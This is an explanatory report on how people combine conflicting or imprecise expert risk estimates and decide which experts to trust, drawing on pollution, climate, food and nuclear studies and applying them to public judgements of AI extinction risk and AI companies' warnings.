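The economist W. Kip Viscusi and his colleagues have done much of the research on this question. For *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked them to choose between two places to live. Two scientific studies gave different rates of a pollution-related disease in Area A, while the rate in Area B was known exactly. A computer program kept changing Area B's rate until the respondent found the two areas equally attractive. The researchers treated that final rate as the respondent's judgement of the risk in Area A.

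For nerve disease, each pair of studies averaged 175 cases per million, so anyone who weighted the two studies equally would answer 175. When the studies reported 150 and 200, the median answer was 175 and the mean was 178. When they reported 110 and 240, the median was 180 and the mean was 191. The typical person therefore came close to averaging even when the studies were far apart. The mean rose largely because 13 of the 58 people in the second group answered 240, giving the lower study no weight.

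The researchers then reversed the order of the two studies, and also told some respondents which was more recent. The table gives the results for the wider pair. Its last column is calculated from the means. For example, 191 is 62% of the way from 110 to 240.

| Order of the studies | Respondents knew which was later | Mean answer | Implied weight on the higher figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110, then 240 | No | 191 | 62% |
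| 240, then 110 | No | 170 | 46% |
| 110, then 240 | Yes | 197 | 67% |
| 240, then 110 | Yes | 159 | 38% |

Order mattered more than which figure was higher. Averaging over the two orders cancels the effect of position and leaves the higher figure with 53% or 54% of the weight for the wider pair and 56% for the narrower pair. Some groups were small (one had 29 people), and the wider pair's excess over 50% is barely distinguishable from chance. Reassuring figures could also produce extreme answers. When respondents knew that the study with the lower figure was the later one, 18 of 74 answered 110.

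In a draft report on the same survey for the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Incorporating Uncertainty in Risk Communication*, Viscusi and Magat (1991) estimated that people who knew the order of the two studies gave the later one about twice as much weight. That is sensible if later studies use better methods, but people also leaned towards the study they read last when they were told only that there were two, which is less sensible. In the example with the 5% prior, doubling the weight of the last figure would give 11.3% if the concerned group spoke last and 6.3% if the sceptics did.

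Another part of the survey suggests that people give high figures extra weight because they fear the worst case. Respondents learned that studies of a fatal lymph cancer averaged 130 cases per million. The studies ranged from 125 to 155 in one group and from 105 to 135 in the other. The spread was 30 in both, but the mean answer was significantly higher in the group whose studies reached 155. The other group's mean was almost exactly 130.

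Respondents in that survey did not know who had carried out the studies. In a later survey about cancer from air pollution, Viscusi and his co-authors told respondents whether the figures came from government scientists, scientists at the polluting company, or one of each. *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1999) reported that people put disproportionate weight on the higher figure whatever its source, particularly when the experts disagreed. Smokers did this less than non-smokers and were more likely to take a simple average.

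The strongest claim about disagreement between institutions comes from Viscusi (1997), as summarised in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows* (Aldy and Viscusi, 2012). When one institution produces two conflicting estimates, people judge the risk to be somewhat worse than the average of the two. The effect is much larger when the estimates come from different institutions, such as a government agency and the meat industry. People then tend to dismiss the low figure and move towards the worst case. Many AI disputes are between institutions, since developers, government institutes and independent critics all publish their own assessments.

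All these surveys infer what people believe from what they choose. Viscusi sets out the reasoning in the 1999 paper. Let U be the value a person places on life in good health and V the value of life with cancer. Let S be the person's own estimate of the uncertain risk and R the known risk they find equally attractive. Then

(1 − S)U + SV = (1 − R)U + RV,

which holds only if R = S (as long as U and V differ). This works for people who care only about the probability of harm. Someone who also dislikes not knowing the risk might believe that it is 175 per million and still treat it as equivalent to a known risk of 190. Part of the weight on the higher figure may therefore be distaste for uncertainty, which affects what people choose and perhaps how worried they are, without changing their estimate of the risk.

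### When people already have a view

Viscusi's respondents knew nothing about the imaginary Area A except what the studies reported, so they had almost no prior belief to weigh against the experts. People hearing about AI usually do have a prior belief, so their situation is closer to that of respondents in a climate survey by the economist Trudy Ann Cameron.

In *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, Cameron (2002) asked 608 college students to forecast the average local temperature for 2011–2020, along with a range they were 95% sure of. They then broke a seal in the booklet and found two more forecasts. One was supposedly from government scientists (65.5 or 66.5 degrees Fahrenheit) and the other from environmental groups (66.5 or 69.5). Cameron varied both figures between booklets. The students then gave a revised forecast.

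On average, the students gave about 43% of the weight to their own earlier forecast and 29% to each outside source. They did not follow the Bayesian rule, under which a source that gave a narrower range would have counted for more. Cameron also found no sign of what Viscusi and Magat had called alarmist learning in 1992, in which people react so strongly that the weights on outside information exceed one, either singly or added together. (In the 1999 paper on smokers, "alarmist" instead means putting too much weight on the higher figure.)

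Cameron's design cannot separate the effect of a forecast's height from the effect of its source, because the environmental groups' forecast was never the lower of the two. The equal weights therefore don't show that students gave no extra credit to the more alarming forecast. Students may have trusted government scientists more but also leaned towards the higher figure, with the two effects cancelling out. The equality also depends on the model's specification. When Cameron added a constant term, the weight on government scientists rose to 0.56, while the weight on environmental groups was 0.32.

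Her clearest result is about what students did when the outside sources disagreed. They relied more on their own forecast, and the wider the gap, the more they did so. In one version of the model, the weight on a student's own forecast is multiplied by

1 + 0.27 × (gap between the two sources in degrees).

At the widest gap in the survey, four degrees, this roughly doubles the weight of people's prior view relative to the two outside sources. Women gave both sources more weight than men did, but in a more detailed version of the model they also moved further toward their own view for each degree of disagreement.

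If people treat AI forecasts in the same way, expert disagreement will widen the gap between people's judgements rather than make everyone more alarmed. For example, suppose one person has a prior of 5%, another has a prior of 40%, and both hear estimates of 0.12% and 20%. If they give their prior and the two estimates equal weight, their judgements are 8.4% and 20.0%. If the disagreement makes each of them double the weight on their prior, their judgements become 7.5% and 25.0%, and the gap grows from about 12 to 17.5 percentage points.

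The two lines of research are compatible. People without a view have to choose among the experts' figures, and some choose the worst one, while people who already have a view can treat the disagreement as a reason to keep it. A new AI system that nobody has heard of may resemble the unknown Area A, but the question of whether AI will end humanity is closer to climate change. Cameron's subjects were students in economics and similar classes, and a temperature forecast is not the probability of a disaster, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for AI.

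### Conflicting and imprecise estimates

An estimate is imprecise when one source, or several in agreement, gives a range. Epoch AI's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview was 3 to 13 months ahead of trend was imprecise, as was METR's finding that the model had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". Estimates conflict when two or more sources give different figures, such as the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%.

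One extremely imprecise estimate came from Britain's mad cow crisis in the 1990s, when, according to Viscusi, a prominent British scientist said that the human form of the disease would kill between 500 and 500,000 British consumers. Aldy and Viscusi report that it had killed about 200 people worldwide by early 2013, fewer than even the low end of that range. Still, the width of the range made it clear to the public that scientists could not yet give an answer.

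People often dislike unknown probabilities even when nobody disagrees about them. In an experiment Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, people could win a prize by drawing from either of two urns, one with a known chance of winning and the other with an unknown chance. Most preferred the known chance, although they had no reason to think the other was worse. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Researchers have found similar behaviour for small probabilities of a loss, which are more relevant to risk evaluations.

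Conflicting estimates can make people doubt the sources in a way that a single range does not. A listener can accept all of one institute's range of 0.12% to 20%, but if one group says 0.12% and another says 20%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the listener has to wonder whether that group is incompetent or dishonest. Viscusi (1997) found that people reacted more strongly to disagreement between institutions than to disagreement within one. This fits the account above, since uncertainty about the number alone would not explain the difference.

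Viscusi's surveys and Cameron's study don't establish that people dislike conflict more than imprecision. The uncertainty in Viscusi's surveys came from rival studies, and Cameron's students always saw two rival forecasts. To compare the reactions directly, researchers would have to show some people a single range and others two rival figures at its ends. The difference matters for AI because many evaluators could honestly present their findings in either form. For example, a panel of experts can publish its members' conflicting estimates or a range they all accept.

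### Error or reasonable caution

Giving more weight to the worse figure can be rational. A chemical company has an obvious reason to play down the harm from its own pollution, so a listener may discount its low figure. But on Viscusi's account, it would be irrational to weigh sources inconsistently. Someone who trusts government scientists more than industry scientists should give the government figure more weight whether it is higher or lower. Respondents in the 1999 survey instead favoured the higher figure, whoever had produced it.

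Some of what looks like alarmism in these respondents may be a sensible response to the sources' motives. A company scientist who reports a higher risk than government does is speaking against the employer's interest, which makes the warning more believable. When industry gives the lower figure, people can discount it because it serves industry's interest. The higher figure therefore deserves extra weight in both cases. This argument fails when both figures come from the same kind of source, but Viscusi (1997) also found a smaller effect in that situation.

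This reasoning is harder to apply to AI because people disagree about whether developers benefit from emphasizing risks or from playing them down. A company that warns about its own model may be admitting something that could bring regulation, or it may be advertising the model's power, as Sam Altman alleged about Mythos Preview.

Caution can also enter a decision without distorting the estimate behind it. Suppose that a protective measure costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. Judged by expected value, the measure is worthwhile when

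p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

Someone can want strong protection against a severe harm without believing the highest estimate of its probability. If a protective measure costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, estimates of 2.4%, 8.4% and 11.3% all justify it, so the decision doesn't depend on how the experts are weighted. If the measure costs 10% of the loss, only the 11.3% estimate justifies it.

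Aldy and Viscusi argue that governments should use the expected value of a risk, not the worst case, because otherwise they will spend too much on poorly understood hazards and too little on familiar ones. Aldy and Viscusi also point out that cautious assumptions compound. Suppose a regulator estimates a risk by multiplying three independent quantities and sets each at its 95th percentile, a value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. They put the chance that the true risk is as high as the estimate at 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or less than 2 in 10,000.

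That calculation understates the chance of a product that large. It counts only the cases where all three quantities exceed their 95th percentiles, but the product can also be that large if one quantity is extremely high and the others are moderately high. If the three follow lognormal distributions (a common shape for quantities that multiply together) with equal spread, the true chance is about 2 in 1,000. The compounding is still real, and it could affect AI forecasts that multiply several probabilities, such as the chances that someone builds a dangerous system, that it escapes control and that nobody can stop it.

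Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, asked Americans how much they would pay to remove two chemicals from drinking water when they were unsure of the risk. The chemicals were BPA, which is in some plastic bottles, and the weedkiller atrazine. The table gives the average yearly amount per household for each.

| Whether the respondent thought the chemical posed a risk to them | BPA | Atrazine |
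| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | $205 | $229 |
| Not sure | $174 | $168 |
| No | $60 | $83 |

Viscusi and colleagues treat these amounts as overreactions. Using a standard value for preventing a death, they calculate that such payments would make sense only if each hazard killed about as many Americans a year as all workplace injuries do. But the survey questions mentioned hormone effects, urinary problems and birth defects in laboratory animals. Respondents may have been paying to avoid those harms, which a comparison based on deaths leaves out.

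The unsure respondents do not look especially irrational either. For atrazine, their figure is 58% of the way from the "no" group's figure to the "yes" group's, which is roughly what you would expect if they thought the chemical had about an even chance of affecting them. For BPA, it is 79% of the way, which is harder to defend unless they thought a risk was quite likely.

The case for caution is stronger when a mistake would be permanent. As Viscusi and colleagues noted in 1991, people who can make the same choice repeatedly should prefer an unknown probability. A gambler can try an unfamiliar slot machine, keep playing if it pays well and leave if it doesn't. Because this reasoning depends on being able to leave, it supports experimenting with an AI tool whose failures are small and visible, but not with a system that might cause an irreversible catastrophe. Lay people who lean towards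 higher estimates of extinction risk may be responding to this difference, though none of the surveys tested whether people make the distinction.

### What moves lay judgements of AI risk

Research on AI itself has mostly tested how people respond to arguments and warnings rather than to conflicting estimates. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that talk of extinction does not distract people from harms AI is already causing, contrary to a common worry. According to a University of Zurich press release, people who encountered apocalyptic warnings remained aware of present threats. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes a post in which Hoes put the number of participants at 10,800 and said that people consistently gave priority to current problems such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

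Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about near-term harms work better than messages about extinction. They report that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, while campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement. They attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and poor intuition for exponential growth. The authors work for organisations involved in campaigning, so they have practical experience of persuading people but also an interest in which message is found to work best.

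These two studies are mainly about people's worries and priorities. A message about job losses could make someone much more concerned about AI without changing their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. That would fit the polls in which extinction was the least common of five fears.

A study of a public event at Harvard asked people for probabilities, using the same survey before and after the event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

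Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people present. The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) chose the same band both times, while 29 chose a higher band afterwards and 6 chose a lower one.

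How far people moved depended on how much they had previously heard about the subject. (One person who had heard nothing is not in the table.)

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

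All these groups started from similar estimates, so having more room to rise does not explain why the newcomers moved more. The weighted-average model would predict this pattern if newcomers gave little weight to their prior belief. The pattern would also appear if the experts had already heard every argument and learned nothing new. The fall in the experts' estimates is weak evidence because it came from two people.

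Newcomers also became more confident after hearing Soares's case and Kestin's objections, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole group. But one person raising objections in an interview differs from two experts defending rival estimates, and the audience may not have seen it as a dispute.

The study can't show how the general public would respond. Participants had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk or none. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened to a speaker who plainly wanted them to. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely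 to skip the second, the average change is too high. Kestin and Soares, who were the two people on stage, acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure.

Other evidence suggests that arguments alone do little to persuade people who already know the subject. The short text that Field gave AI professionals barely changed their views, and the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups still disagreed widely after weeks of discussion. Six of the concerned participants in that project lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to events outside the debate, saying that policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

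None of these AI studies randomly assigned people to hear experts agree or disagree about the same evaluation. Lay people who hear estimates of 0.12% and 20% might average them, focus on the 20%, or return to their earlier view, and we can only guess which from research on pollution and climate. An experiment could test this by giving some people one figure, others both figures in either order, and others a range from 0.12% to 20%. It would need to measure concern separately from estimated probability.

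## How people decide which experts to believe

People who cannot check a technical claim judge its source instead. They consider whether the source knows the subject, what it stands to gain, whether it shares their values and how it has behaved before. In the weighted-average model, these judgements help to set how much weight people give each expert's figure. Nearly all the research is about nuclear power, food and other older hazards. In an American experiment on AI, changing the messenger made almost no difference.

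### Why people think experts disagree

People who hear experts contradict each other tend to look for a reason. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, considered six reasons a layperson might give. The subject may be too complex to predict, it may be partly random, or scientists may not have learned enough about it yet. Or the experts may be incompetent, biased by money or ideology, or unwilling to admit how unsure they are.

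Dieckmann and colleagues asked 342 American adults to rate forecasts on subjects such as unemployment, terrorism and sea level. Participants rated how often experts disagree about each one, how complex and random the subject is, and how knowledgeable, competent, biased and candid the forecasters are. The researchers then looked for the ratings that best predicted perceived disagreement across 56 forecasts, none of them about AI. They did this separately for people with higher and lower scores on tests of numeracy (skill with numbers) and reasoning, and for people who said they knew more or less about the subject. They did not ask anyone directly why experts disagree.

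| Group | Ratings that went with more perceived disagreement | Share of variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher test scores | More complexity, more randomness, more bias | 46% |
| Lower test scores | Less competence | 11% |
| More self-rated knowledge | More bias | 25% |
| Less self-rated knowledge | Less competence | 20% |

People who thought they knew a subject attributed disagreement among experts to the experts' motives rather than to the difficulty of the subject. On average, they scored no better on a test of number skills than people who didn't think they knew the subject.

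These are only correlations. Someone may think crime forecasters often disagree and are incompetent without believing that one explains the other. The averages are also noisy, because only about 40 people rated each forecast, even before the researchers split the raters into groups. In the group with lower test scores, perceived competence explained little of the variation.

Researchers who ask people directly why experts disagree get different answers. In an American survey that Dieckmann and colleagues describe, 55% of respondents ticked every explanation offered: incompetence, self-interest and lack of knowledge. In Finnish interviews about food additives, less educated people mostly said that the knowledge was hard to obtain, while more educated people blamed self-interest, which is close to the reverse of the American pattern.

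A later study, *Why do scientists disagree?* (Dieckmann and Johnson, 2019), casts doubt on the role of numeracy. Participants read about a real dispute over dietary salt or nanotechnology and rated 17 possible causes. Reasoning ability made no separate difference to their ratings once the researchers controlled for political views, belief in conspiracy theories, knowledge of science and general faith in science. In the nanotechnology dispute, people with little faith in science rated every kind of cause higher, including the complexity of the subject. They seem to have been expressing a general mistrust of scientists more than judging what caused this particular dispute.

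How much people suspect self-interest depends on the dispute. They were less likely to suspect it in an argument about dark matter, where it is hard to see how anyone could profit. German research reviewed by Dieckmann and Johnson found that people were more suspicious of motives when one scientist worked in industry and the other at a university. Disputes between an AI developer and an academic critic also set industry against academia, so they probably raise the same suspicion.

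The Americans in Dieckmann and Johnson's study also did not distinguish between scientists who use different methods and scientists who differ in competence. Dieckmann and Johnson suggest that some people may not realise there can be more than one competent way to study a problem. If so, those people would assume somebody had made a mistake when GPT-6 Astra received two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, even though both came from legitimate software set-ups.

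None of this shows which expert people believe. A person who thinks both sides are biased may ignore both or side with the one whose bias they find less objectionable.

### Shared values and past performance

*Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003) gives an influential account of how people choose whom to rely on. It distinguishes trust from confidence, which people often treat as the same thing in everyday speech. People trust someone when they judge that the person has similar values to their own, particularly the values that matter to them at that moment. Their confidence in a person or organisation depends on how that person or organisation has performed in the past. Either attitude can lead people to cooperate, and the two sometimes affect each other.

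Experiments on advice about risk support a distinction between the quality of an adviser's past advice and the similarity of the adviser's values to the listener's. Each affected how people behaved, and neither effect changed the size of the other.

Someone could have confidence in an AI developer without trusting it. They might expect its published test scores to be accurate because earlier ones were, but doubt that it would withhold a dangerous product that could make a lot of money. Another person might trust a campaign group that shares their priorities but have no confidence in its forecasts.

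Confidence needs a record that outsiders can see. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) gives the example of a weather forecaster, whose listeners find out the same afternoon whether it rained. Some AI risk evaluations are somewhat similar in that they can be checked. For example, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, which gave outsiders a way to check its claims later. A forecast of human extinction by 2100 cannot build up a record in time to be useful, so people who have to judge it can only rely on the forecaster's record in other matters or on shared values. This is an inference from the model, since Siegrist and colleagues were studying electromagnetic fields rather than AI.

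In two British postal surveys, one about mobile phones and one about contaminated building land, Eiser and White asked people how much they trusted various sources. Scientists and doctors scored high, while businesses and the national government scored low, as in many other surveys. Friends and family also scored high, even though respondents to the phone survey thought their friends knew less about the risks than they did. Eiser and White suspect that people were reporting whether they trust their friends in general rather than about these risks.

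The many qualities that go with trust can be reduced to knowledge, concern for the public, and honesty. Politicians and industry do worst on concern and honesty. An AI company that responds to distrust by hiring more eminent researchers would improve its reputation for knowledge, but people may instead doubt its honesty or its concern for the public.

Researchers disagree about when trust matters most. Siegrist and Cvetkovich surveyed 90 students about 25 hazards and reported in 2000 that trust in the authorities was related to perceived risk only among people who felt they knew little about the hazard. This is plausible, because someone who understands a risk has less need to rely on others. A later paper, *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, adds that the relation also depends on how morally important the person considers the issue.

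A much larger study contradicted the original finding about knowledge. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge, Control, and Time?*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people the same questions about 33 hazards. In analyses they had not planned in advance, they also found signs that trust matters more to people who feel they lack personal control over a threat. Most people have very little control over how companies build AI, so if this is right, trust could matter a great deal for AI even among people who know the subject well. But the result is exploratory, and the sample was young and made up of students and paid online participants.

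These surveys are also hard to interpret because someone who already fears a technology may distrust the people in charge of it for that reason, which would produce the same correlation as distrust causing the fear. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked, and that most studies reveal little about causation because they are surveys.

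### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that conflicts over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy, not a result of public ignorance or irrationality. He thought social and technological changes had made these conflicts worse by steadily destroying trust. Part of his case was what he called the asymmetry principle, that people build trust slowly but can lose it instantly after a single mishap.

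His evidence came from 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant. Some were favourable, such as that the plant kept good records, and others were unfavourable, such as that an inspection had found its records poor. The unfavourable statements lowered people's trust more than the favourable ones raised it.

A perfectly rational person would often react in the same way. Suppose you want to know whether a plant's operator is careful or careless. Bayes' rule gives

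odds after an event = odds before × P(event if careful) / P(event if careless).

Suppose you are 80% sure that an operator is careful, which is odds of 4 to 1. You believe a careful operator has a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year and a careless one has a 10% chance. An accident multiplies the odds by 1/10, and your confidence falls to 29%. A year without an accident multiplies them by 99/90, and your confidence rises to only 81%. After an accident, it would take about 24 years without another to get back to 80%. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry will appear whenever failures are rare, because almost any operator will probably get through a given year without an accident. An AI company that releases a model without incident gains little trust for the same reason.

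In *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues asked whether Slovic's result depended on what people already thought of nuclear power. In two surveys about the nuclear and food industries, they found that people who initially distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. People who distrusted the nuclear industry also found bad news more informative than good news. Trust and distrust therefore both tend to last, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one mishap destroys everyone's trust.

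Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested this explanation with 396 people in Britain, where most opinion was against genetically modified food. On average, bad news again had more effect than good news. But people with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news had more effect in its own right only among people with intermediate attitudes.

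Slovic's claim therefore seems to hold best for the undecided. On AI, the nearest equivalent may be the people who tell Pew they are equally concerned and excited. An incident would probably move these people more than a reassuring test result would, while committed critics and enthusiasts would each see the incident as confirming their views. But nobody has run Poortinga and Pidgeon's test on AI.

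Trust depends on the kind of news people hear as well as whether it is good or bad. Eiser and White report that information about an organisation's policies affects trust more than information about single events, because a policy covers many cases. If so, a developer's standing rule that outsiders may test every model before release should build more trust than one well-run test, and dropping the rule should do more damage than one bad test.

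### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The experiments above describe an institution's conduct in only a line or two of text. The sociologist Brian Wynne instead interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, north-west England, who had to deal with government scientists for years after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. His study has become the standard example of people judging experts by how they behave.

In May 1986 heavy rain brought radioactive caesium from Chernobyl down on the Cumbrian hills. Officials first said there was nothing to worry about, but in June the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep. It expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, because its scientists thought, based on how caesium behaves in clay, that it would soon become locked in the soil. In the acidic, peaty soil of the hills, plants kept absorbing the caesium, the sheep kept eating it, and on some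 farms the restrictions lasted until 2012.

The farmers knew little about radioactivity, but they knew enough about hill farming to see that the experts did not know much about it. Officials suggested keeping the sheep longer in the valleys, where there was less contamination, but the farmers knew this would use up grass they needed later in the year. In one trial, researchers spread a mineral that binds caesium on several plots and fenced sheep in on each. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens, and the researchers eventually abandoned the trial for much the same reason.

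The farmers also lived near Sellafield, a nuclear site where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and many remembered the secrecy that followed. They suspected that some of the contamination was older than Chernobyl. Scientists told them that the mix of caesium isotopes proved otherwise, but later acknowledged that a substantial part of it came from earlier sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests.

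Wynne used the case to criticise the deficit model, the idea that people reject expert advice because they don't understand the science. He argued that the farmers lost trust because the scientists had been certain, turned out to be wrong, played down the mistake and did not ask people who could have corrected them. Teaching the farmers more physics, in his view, would not have restored that trust. In Siegrist and colleagues' terms, the farmers lost confidence because the scientists performed poorly, and lost trust because the officials did not seem to care about what mattered to farmers.

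This study covers one case, in a place with an unusual history, and interviews can't separate the effects of the failed prediction, Sellafield and lost income. A grievance against an institution can also lead people to false conclusions, though the farmers were at least partly right about the older contamination.

The nearest equivalents in AI to Wynne's farmers are people who know the setting where a model would be used or cause harm. People who defend a hospital's network know whether it resembles AISI's simulated networks, which had no active defenders. The maintainers of the program curl could judge Mythos Preview's reports on their code better than almost anyone. An evaluator who consults such people gets better information and gives them less reason to feel ignored. Most people have no comparable knowledge of AI, so they are in a weaker position than the farmers were, though they can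 still notice whether a company admits its errors.

### Warnings and resignations at AI companies

People can read a company's warning about its own product either as a confession against interest or as an advertisement, as in the charge of "fear-based marketing" against Anthropic. The same rule used above for accidents shows how much depends on the reading:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × P(warning if dangerous) / P(warning if not dangerous).

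Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The probabilities in the table are again only illustrative.

| How the listener reads the company | Chance it would warn if the model were dangerous | Chance it would warn if not | Listener's judgement after the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It warns reluctantly | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| It often warns to attract attention | 80% | 60% | 25% |
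| It warns about every model | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Someone who sees the warning as an advertisement learns very little from it, so they have no reason to think the model is safer than before.

A company's actions alongside a warning can help people decide whether to read it as a confession or an advertisement. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview from general release, which fits a confession better. It also gained publicity and closer relations with some of the world's largest companies, which fits an advertisement. The same company, or the same executive, can have both motives.

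A warning is harder to dismiss as marketing when a researcher leaves a highly paid job to give it, as one Anthropic researcher did in September 2026. The researcher gives up a high salary, which a chief executive giving an interview does not. Economists call this kind of action a costly signal, because it costs too much for someone to take it without meaning it. The signal is weaker if the person leaves for a rival or has a book to sell.

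When someone makes a personal sacrifice to issue a warning, such as resigning, it is mainly evidence that they believe the warning, not that the warning is correct. In a company with a thousand employees whose estimates of the danger vary widely, those who resign in alarm will mostly be among the most worried, so one departure is weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks. A listener would learn more from the proportion of a safety team that had left, or from specific information about the company's conduct that others could check.

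### Distrust of AI companies and belief in their warnings

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in them, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

People can distrust someone and still share that person's fears. In the same poll, 74% of respondents distrusted the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, a fear some of those leaders have voiced. Because these shares add up to 147%, at least 47% of American adults both distrust the leaders and share the fear.

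This overlap does not show that people accept the warnings as confessions. They may have been worried already, or they may have become worried because of academics, films or the news. Some may distrust the leaders because of their own worry, reasoning that anyone who believed in the danger would stop building the technology. Quinnipiac also asked about trust in general, so a person could answer "none at all" because they think the leaders lie about the risks, or because they think the leaders are sincere but care too little about everyone else.

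The poll is clearer about what distrustful people want. Since 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards, at least 60% must both distrust the leaders and support such standards. Poortinga and Pidgeon found something similar for genetically modified food. The conditions their British respondents considered especially important for trust in regulation included making companies liable for any damage and making a test available that could detect modified produce. Both would protect people without requiring them to trust what companies say.

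A survey about the 2023 statement on extinction offers evidence of how people respond to a specific warning. The one-sentence statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included academic researchers and the heads of leading AI companies. Survey researchers asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why, then sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed by theme. A comment could fall under more than one theme.

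| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The researchers' list of themes did not include accusations of hype or self-interest against the signatories. It did include an objection that only two people raised, that AI has no physical body, so such accusations would probably have appeared if they had been common. The people who rejected the warning in 2023 therefore seem mostly to have disputed what it said rather than criticized the signatories.

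There are good reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The statement's text does not include the signatories' names, so some respondents may have had no one in mind to distrust. People also don't always know their own reasons, and the comments may be justifications they thought of afterwards. The survey came well before Mythos Preview and the summer of 2026, and a new one might well show more suspicion.

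The most common objection also concerns values more than facts. Someone who says climate change matters more may still accept that AI carries some risk. Younger respondents gave this kind of reason more often than older ones (43% to 28%). The theory of shared values would predict that such people listen more readily to a warning from someone who clearly shares their other priorities, but the survey did not test this.

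### Experiments that vary the source

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether the messenger matters by randomly varying who delivered the same message. Their experiment included 2,142 American adults. The treatment groups read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist about AI's effect on the environment, which was either positive (AI saves energy in buildings) or negative (AI uses as much electricity as whole countries). A control group read nothing.

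Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5, so people started out close to neutral.

| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures are differences from the control group. Switching from the negative to the positive message moved the average answer by about 50 points, while switching the messenger moved it by two points at most. The pattern was similar for nearly every other outcome, including support for regulation and subsidies. The messenger had a statistically significant effect on only one outcome, how strongly people preferred a refrigerator with AI to a traditional one. With more than a dozen outcomes, that one result could easily be due to chance.

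People who read the negative message also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points, even though the message did not mention that topic. The positive message had no clear effect on that question. This looks like another case of bad news having more influence than good news, but the positive message was about energy efficiency in buildings, while the negative one was about AI technologies more broadly.

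The experiment does not show that people ignore sources. Both versions rested on scientific authority, since the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. Neither messenger had an obvious stake in the answer, and nobody heard from a company, a campaigner or a former employee. Participants also saw only one message, so they did not have to choose between sources. Judging the source should matter most when two messages conflict. Brodeur and colleagues have shown that a single uncontested message about AI can shift people's answers a long way, at least immediately after they read it.

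A Chinese experiment from April 2026 used a wider range of sources. In *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026), 635 adults each viewed an imitation post from the social network Weibo for 40 seconds. The post described an AI risk that the researchers had classed as visible or invisible. It came from one of six sources: scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI. Participants rated the information's credibility and their fear of AI, and they reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading.

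This design could show whether people find a warning more credible when it comes from the industry itself, which is close to asking whether they take such a warning as an admission or as advertising. Zhang's description of the dataset covers the design and measures but does not report which sources people believed.

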